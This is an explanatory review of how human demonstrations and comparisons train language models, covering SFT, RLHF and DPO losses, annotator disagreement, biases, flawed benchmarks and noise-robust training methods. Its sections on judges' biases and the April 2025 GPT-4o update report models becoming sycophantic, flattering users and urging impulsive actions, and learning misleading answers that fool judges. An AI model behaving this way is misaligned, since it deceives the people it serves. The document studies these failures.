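# Post-training language models with unreliable human demonstrations and comparisons

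## How demonstrations and comparisons train a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers make one useful in two phases. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts text from the internet and books well. The model then has a great deal of knowledge but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it still completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well write three more in the same style. The second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant.

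Post-training uses two kinds of data from people. A demonstration is an example answer to a prompt, which the model learns to imitate. A comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People sometimes make mistakes in both because they are tired, rushed, or don't know the right answer, and they make more mistakes as the tasks get harder. Researchers do not yet know how much these mistakes limit the finished model, or whether post-training still works on tasks that people can barely judge.

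### Training on demonstrations

Post-training usually begins with supervised finetuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the demonstrations. For *N* prompts *x* with demonstrations *y*, training minimizes the average negative log-probability that the model *p* gives to the demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every demonstration a probability of one. It does not depend on whether a demonstration is correct. If the third line of a worked solution contains a mistake, training pulls the model towards the mistake as strongly as towards the lines around it. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SFT as imitation of an expert and note that it depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

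*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later work followed. It describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for a dataset of roughly 13,000 prompts.

### Training on comparisons

Relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. To train on them, developers need a link between choices and quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward *r*, a single number for how good the answer is, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

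$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person picks the answer with the higher reward. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by one point, and 95% when they differ by three. The model therefore allows for people occasionally picking the worse answer, most often when the two are close. If people reliably prefer a bad kind of answer, the estimated reward for that kind will be too high, because the model doesn't account for consistent errors.

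Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its original form uses this formula to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. Writing *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the rejected one, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which in words means: adjust the scores until the choices that people made look as probable as possible. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so that one ranking yielded anywhere from 6 to 36 comparisons. The result was an imperfect copy of its teachers. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time.

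The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), nudges the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximizes has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over the answers that π writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. The coefficient β controls the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β allows less change. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the kinds of answers that the SFT model writes, and its scores become unreliable for other kinds. Training past the point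 where a higher score means a better answer is called overoptimization.

The procedure worked very well when the supervision was fairly reliable. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution: for any reward *r*, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

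$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is thus the old one reweighted in favour of high-reward answers, with *Z* making the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by *e* to the power 1/β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

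The next step is to solve this equation for *r*. The reward becomes β times the log-ratio of new to old probability, plus a term in *Z* that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward *Z* term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

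Minimizing the loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders contrary to their labels. This is efficient when the labels are right, but when a label is wrong and the model had the order right, the update pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

Strictly speaking, DPO does not use reinforcement learning, but researchers commonly count it as a form of RLHF, and "RLHF" here refers to both methods.

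Pipelines have changed since InstructGPT. Production teams now repeat the cycle with fresh data instead of running it once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two openly documented pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip training on preferences where such checks exist. Models also now supply much of the data. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote the answer marked as better and a very small one wrote the answer marked as worse.

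Developers still use preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, keeps a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which no program can verify. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Errors remain a concern when another model does the judging, since the model being trained may inherit the judge's biases.

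### What makes supervision unreliable

The supervisor is whoever supplies the demonstrations or comparisons, and the student is the model that learns from them. Supervision is unreliable when a sizeable share of the demonstrations contain mistakes, or when the comparisons often favour the worse answer. Both the share of errors and their pattern matter.

A random error is unrelated to the content of the answer. For example, a teacher copying marks into a register will occasionally enter one in the wrong row, and this is as likely to happen with a good essay as a bad one. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of answer, as when the teacher always gives tidy handwriting a few marks too many. Extra judges help a great deal with random errors. If five people judge independently and each errs one time in five, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five favor tidy handwriting,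 the majority will make the same mistake.

Human supervisors make both random and systematic errors, but the systematic ones seem to be the bigger concern on hard tasks. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) expect errors on such tasks to come from failures of reasoning and from social biases. They warn that older remedies for noisy data, many of which assume random label flips, may not work for these errors.

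Annotators' mistakes have three recurring causes: too little time, too little skill, and answers that look better than they are. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) consider how far better practice could remove each. They treat shortage of time and attention as tractable. Employers often pay annotators a fixed sum per example, which rewards cutting corners, but they can change the payment scheme. The resulting mistakes can be systematic. For example, annotators who must check that a text satisfies certain constraints may all drift towards evasive answers.

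Lack of skill is harder to fix, since people can't judge some answers correctly even with full information and unlimited time. Casper and colleagues class both this problem and misleading answers as fundamental limits, meaning that a full solution to either would no longer be a form of RLHF. A reward model learns what people approve of, and people tend to approve of a confident tone. In a robotics experiment cited by Casper and colleagues, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked alike in the images. Training encourages misleading answers because it reinforces whatever scores well, and an answer that fools the judge scores as well as a good one.

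### Why flawed supervision might still be enough

Evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing the correct behaviour. For example, a diner who could never cook a dish can still tell that it is burnt. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that this is true for many tasks. If so, comparisons can train a model to perform better than its supervisors could demonstrate.

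They acknowledge an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer amounts to answering the question. They reply that the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That may be so, but it depends on the judge noticing when an explanation is bad, and judges tend to miss wrong reasoning when it is fluent. In their argument, "easier" also means only that a task needs less labour, less effort or fewer insights, so a judge can find a task easier and still get it wrong.

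The other source of hope is that post-training may have little to teach. According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (2023), a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training only selects the style and format in which to use them. *LIMA* accordingly used a finetuning set of just 1,000 prompts and answers. On this view, a supervisor only has to show the model what task to do, and need not be able to do it well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to weak supervisors, who would only have to draw out what a stronger model already knows. The paper also describes the alternative, in which the strong model learns to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because that is what it is trained to do.

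The hypothesis has some support in a more precise form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then ask how short that program can be if it can call a trained model. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, but a far shorter one was enough after post-training.

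Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more finetuning than the hypothesis suggests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that a base model given only superficial changes remained behind its fully trained counterpart, particularly on school mathematics and questions that test truthfulness. This literature also doesn't directly address errors in the guidance a model receives. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the tasks' own training data to help build their short programs, and their result shows how little guidance a model needs but leaves open how wrong that guidance can be.

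If outputs are easy to judge, comparisons would be trustworthy, but this would not help with bad demonstrations. If the model has latent ability, that could compensate for problems with either. Experiments can test both claims, at least in principle.

### Stand-ins for an unreliable supervisor

Human errors in training data are hard to study because the tasks where people err most usually have no answer key. If specialists cannot tell which of two long proofs is sound, an experimenter cannot count their mistakes or tell whether the model trained on their judgments improved. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers and deliberately make the supervisor worse.

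One way to study unreliable supervision is to use a small language model as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues finetune a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also train the larger model separately on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They then measure how much of the gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained model the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the correctly trained model 80%, the student has closed half the gap. Weak-to-strong generalization means that a student outperforms its supervisor in this way.

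Ye and colleagues extend the arrangement to written answers and to both stages of post-training. Their small model writes the demonstrations, and a classifier built on the same small model chooses between the two answers in each pair.

Small models are cheap and quick to use, and they imitate human weakness better than random label flips do because their errors depend on the content of the example. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why using small models in place of people may overstate how well the student would learn from human supervision. First, large models know a lot about how people think and write, so they may imitate human mistakes more readily than those of a small model. Second, pretraining text contains examples of people doing the tested tasks well, which may make those abilities easier to draw out than abilities no human has displayed.

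The alternative is to use human workers but limit their time. Ye and colleagues told paid workers to spend one to two minutes writing an answer and thirty seconds to a minute on a comparison. The resulting errors are human, but they come from rushing through tasks that the same workers could do with more time. The researchers concede that these errors may be a poor guide to those caused by a lack of ability.

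Each kind of evidence about unreliable supervision involves a compromise. Annotation records and deployed models show errors that real supervisors made, but rarely isolate the cause. Mathematical theory can derive the effects of an assumed type of error, but can't establish which type people make. Simulations with small models let researchers change one factor at a time and score the results against an answer key. Studies of people working in a hurry use human judgement, but on fairly easy material. Experiments on tasks beyond the supervisor's ability come closest to the situation that motivates this research.

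## Errors in real annotation and in models trained on user approval

### How often annotators agree

Developers can't count annotators' mistakes without an answer key, so they measure agreement, which is how often two people choose the same answer from a pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

OpenAI's early work on summarization did badly on a similar measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators read a Reddit post and picked the best of several summaries. They made the same choice as the researchers only 38% of the time. Random choices would match less than half the time with more than two options, but the disagreement still affected the finished model, which wrote summaries that the annotators liked and the researchers thought fairly poor.

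OpenAI then put far more effort into its annotators. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), it wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, paid by the hour and dismissed the weakest workers. Anthropic supervised its crowdworkers less closely when collecting data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The workers chatted with a model about topics they chose and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers checked the quality of the workers' writing but not of their judgments. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would serve about as well as a smaller, more closely checked one.

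These two projects and InstructGPT reported the following rates:

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Two annotators | 72% |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Annotator and researcher | 73% on average |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 65% on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two annotators who produced training data | 73% |
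| InstructGPT (2022) | Two annotators who produced none | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Crowdworker and researcher | 63% |

Lighter checking may explain Anthropic's lower figure, since InstructGPT also covered a wide range of tasks. But the InstructGPT figures measure agreement among annotators, while Anthropic's measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. It may be lower only because those two groups wanted different things from an assistant.

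### Disagreement is not the same as error

Two people can disagree without either being wrong, for example when one summary covers more of a post and the other is easier to read. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people judging independently agree only 61% of the time when the answers' rewards differ by one point, and 50% of the time when the rewards are equal. A low agreement rate may therefore mean only that the answers were close in quality.

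The summarization data fit this explanation. Researchers agreed most often when they compared a human-written summary with one from an SFT model, and least often when both summaries came from the same RLHF model. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, presumably in part because they noticed things they had missed and in part because one researcher deferred to another.

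This matters for training because a model's answers become more alike in quality as it improves. Anthropic's reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. Anthropic suggests several possible reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two good answers tend to have similar scores.

If every disagreement came from an independent mistake, the agreement rate would reveal the error rate. Suppose that each annotator picks the better summary with probability *p*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

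$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72% implies a *p* of about 0.83, or one mistake in every six comparisons. The majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth person of the same accuracy 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had enough overlapping labels to test this, and found that a single annotator agreed with them 72% of the time and the majority of three 77%, close to the prediction. Much of the disagreement about these summaries therefore behaved like random error. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

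The calculation fails for systematic errors, which can raise agreement. Annotators who always picked the longer summary would agree 100% of the time, no matter how often it was worse. The InstructGPT annotators who produced no training data had not taken the screening test. They agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened annotators did, but that doesn't mean they were better judges.

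One apparent way to measure annotation errors is to compare annotators' choices with experts'. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gathers published figures of this kind and estimates that 20–40% of the preferences used in training are wrong. For crowd workers judging answers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the figure is 19–37%. These estimates count a choice as wrong if it differs from a reference judgement, such as an expert's, which is reasonable if the experts would agree among themselves.

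### Experts disagree too

Experts sometimes barely agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

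The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 commonly count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

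Very little of this disagreement looks like carelessness. Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", or how clearly the model stated its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that they had given high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, but averaging the scores produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

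The study probably overstates how unreliable comparisons would be. A psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague does will still prefer the same answer in each pair, but this version of the intraclass correlation treats the difference in strictness as unreliability. But strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together almost perfectly, while another's were nearly unrelated, so the two would probably have ranked many answers differently. Because the study had only three raters, it shows that trained experts can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

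A developer facing this kind of disagreement has to decide which standard the model should follow. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the average of the competing standards.

### What judges reward besides correctness

Agreement rates don't reveal errors that annotators share, so researchers have to look for these in other ways. One way is to vary a single feature of the answers and see whether people's choices change. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) did this with assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and an answer's tone also affected how they marked its errors. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of mistake but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

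Anthropic explicitly told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often chose replies containing links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with a single click. The researchers had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

The reward model trained on these choices had a similar weakness. It strongly preferred a fluent explanation of how US presidential elections work to an admission of ignorance, although the explanation put the winning threshold at 250 electors instead of 270. This example may be slightly unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand and the reward model had trained only on text from models. But in all three of its most confident mistakes on the same test, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest, unhelpful one.

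Judges also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear, at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The paper described each pair of replies with 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from them. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

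More recent work suggests the effect is real but fairly small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data along with two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was the right response. The paper also cites an analysis of four datasets, which found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers.

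A small margin in the comparisons can still have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by *e* squared, or about seven. Real training doesn't reach that optimum exactly, and other rewards may counteract the bias.

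Users may not notice sycophancy either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If those findings hold, asking people whether a model is trustworthy is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

Length is harder to classify as a bias, because a longer summary can include more of the original post, and annotators who chose the longer one often had a good reason. Stiennon and colleagues found that their RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, and that length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage. After they controlled for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before. The RLHF models improved most on coverage.

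### Mistakes in material that experts wrote and checked

Demonstrations are harder to audit than comparisons because few developers publish them. Tests for language models provide indirect evidence about errors in demonstrations, because experts also write many of these tests and other people have a strong incentive to find the mistakes.

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 fixed 135 problems and dropped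 12, together 42% of the collection.

Software tests have similar problems. SWE-bench tasks ask a model to repair real programs, and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. OpenAI knew that many of the original tasks were faulty, so in 2024 it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the checks required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

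OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably much lower. But the flawed tasks found among them still make up 16% of the 500 that had passed the first review.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 of them were broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249. Some checks rejected correct solutions, while others let incomplete ones pass. These tasks are weaker evidence than FrontierMath about how carefully experts work, because a program extracted them from the history of software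 projects. The programmers who wrote the original descriptions and checks were working with each other and did not intend to set an exam.

These percentages come from tests, not training data, and they don't carry over to demonstrations, because test writers look for problems at the limit of what models can do and most demonstrations are far easier. But writing a demonstration for a hard problem is much the same work as writing its answer key, so experts who do it probably make many mistakes too, and a round of review probably misses a good share of them. Researchers have found flaws in training data that annotators had rated flawless. Faulty automatic checks would also directly harm training if developers used them in reinforcement learning, since the model would lose reward for correct solutions.

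### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Besides the judgments of paid annotators and experts, companies with popular products can train on the reactions of their users. An update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, showed how training on user reactions can go wrong.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company had realised that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

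The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already used several reward signals, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

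OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before its release, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery, a test based on their approval will favour a flattering model, just as the training did.

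Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although their concerns were mostly about tone and style and they did not specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. These measures mostly add evaluations that don't depend on immediate reactions to the model.

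### User approval and annotators' judgements

A paid annotator compares two or more answers and follows instructions about what to reward, and an employer can check the work. A user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button typically reacts to one answer, has no instructions, and clicks only when they choose to. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct or only that it was pleasant to read.

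Users know what they wanted, which gives them one advantage over annotators. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's annotators had to infer the intent behind prompts that other people had written, and may have got it wrong. But a sycophantic answer flatters the user, whereas an annotator has little reason to enjoy reading that a stranger's business plan is brilliant.

Anthropic's crowdworkers were somewhere between hired annotators and ordinary users. They were paid and told to reward honesty, but they were judging replies to their own messages, which may be one reason why agreement with the user predicted their choices so well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* likewise concludes that the pressure towards agreement depends partly on how a project sets up its annotation.

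It is hard to tell from any of these cases how much damage the bad labels did. OpenAI found that each change in the GPT-4o update looked beneficial on its own, and it has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The older annotation projects have the same limitation, because they differed in models, tasks and training methods as well as label quality. To measure the effect of label quality alone, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same prompts with better and worse labels.

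Stiennon and colleagues tried removing doubtful labels from their summarization data. The reward model became less accurate when they left out comparisons that annotators felt less confident about, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. At that level of error, even the poorer labels seem to have contained useful information. But filtering also shrinks the dataset, so the experiment could not show how much better the model would have been with the same number of comparisons and fewer mistakes.

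## What theory predicts about random and systematic errors

The simplest way to predict what label errors do to training is to assume that they are random flips.

### Random flips in comparisons

Let *p* be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A to answer B. Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the annotator's real choice. The label favours A if the annotator chose A and no flip occurred, or if the annotator chose B and a flip did occur:

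$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$$

If A is preferred with probability *p* = 0.8 and labels are flipped at rate ε = 0.2, the labels favour A 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Flipping therefore shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

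Random errors shrink large gaps the most, so a very bad answer looks less bad than it is. With ε at 0.2, labels favour an answer at most 80% of the time, however bad the alternative is. If careful annotators would split 95 to 5, the true gap is 2.94, but the gap implied by the labels is only 1.21.

Flips also increase the amount of data needed. In the example, the preference for A shrinks by a factor of 1−2ε, from 30 points above an even split to 18. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting the weaker preference takes roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. These rates are the ends of the 20–40% range that Gao and colleagues estimated for real preference data. If all of those errors were random, a developer at the lower end could compensate by collecting about three times as many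 comparisons.

### Losses that correct for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the training loss. Write *L*(*y_w*, *y_l*) for the ordinary DPO loss on a labelled pair, and *L*(*y_l*, *y_w*) for the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of combining them. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which they credit to earlier work by Mitchell, adds the reversed loss, and their own robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts it:

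$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the example above, ordinary DPO would learn the gap of 0.75. The best fit under cDPO is even smaller, at 0.44, because cDPO discounts labels that flips have already weakened. This makes training more cautious but does not correct the errors. The best fit under rDPO is 1.39, the gap that clean labels would have given, because averaging its loss over correct and flipped labels cancels the reversed terms and leaves exactly the loss on clean data.

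DPO weights each pair by the probability that the model's current implicit rewards give to the opposite label. With ε at 0.2, rDPO adds 0.33 to that weight and cDPO subtracts 0.2. rDPO therefore makes larger updates on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Its weight also never falls below a third, so if each pair has only one label, the loss keeps decreasing as the model becomes more certain of that label, right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

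The main theorem confirms the estimate of 1/(1−2ε)² for the extra data rDPO needs. It covers a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and requires the SFT model's answers to vary enough to reveal each feature's effect. In less favourable conditions, the bound on the lost reward falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times the data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves this to the square root, so halving the bound takes only four times the data. Similar corrections exist for separate reward models, including one in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026).

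### When judges prefer the wrong answer

Suppose judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain right one 70% of the time. The learned gap is then 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. The measured preference will usually lie within nine points of 70% after 100 comparisons, and within one point after 10,000. The extra data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A majority vote of five independent judges is worse than a single judge, because it picks the wrong answer 84% of the time.

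A corrected loss can't fix this from the labels alone. If labels favour the right answer 30% of the time, it could be that careful judges prefer it 30% of the time and no labels are flipped, or that they prefer it 80% of the time and 83% of labels for this kind of pair are flipped. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as an answer key or a better judge.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this rate from the lengths of the answers, the probability the model assigns to the text, and DPO's implicit rewards for the two answers. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can favour the answer that the annotator rejected, which could in principle correct a systematic error.

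However, the estimates depend on the model being trained. Xu and colleagues rely on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorize individual noisy labels. But annotators' shared taste for fluent prose is also a general pattern, so the model may learn it early and treat the labels that contradict it as mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes existing methods for content-dependent errors as largely heuristic, with no guarantee of removing the bias.

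Hiring more annotators helps only with the biases they don't share. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves a version of this for DPO. The trained model receives the prompt and the answer without the annotator's identity, so its implicit reward can absorb a bias common to all annotators but not their individual deviations from it. If a preference for length adds 1.0 to one annotator's log-odds of choosing the longer answer and 0.2 to another's, the shared part is the average, 0.6, which can become a reward for length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction at once, and that a reward model will probably absorb the shift.

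### How the KL penalty changes the result

With only two answers, the optimum of the RLHF objective reduces to a sum of log-odds, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use to study DPO:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model would be right if the SFT model started out giving the right answer 30% of the time (log-odds of −0.85).

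| Comparisons | Learned gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | +1.39 | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% random flips | +0.75 | 48% | 66% | 99.9% |
| Judges prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time | −0.85 | 16% | 7% | under 0.01% |

A smaller β makes up for random flips because it enlarges whatever gap remains, but it also enlarges a gap that systematic errors have pushed in the wrong direction. A developer who sees disappointing results and can't tell which kind of error caused them therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower β.

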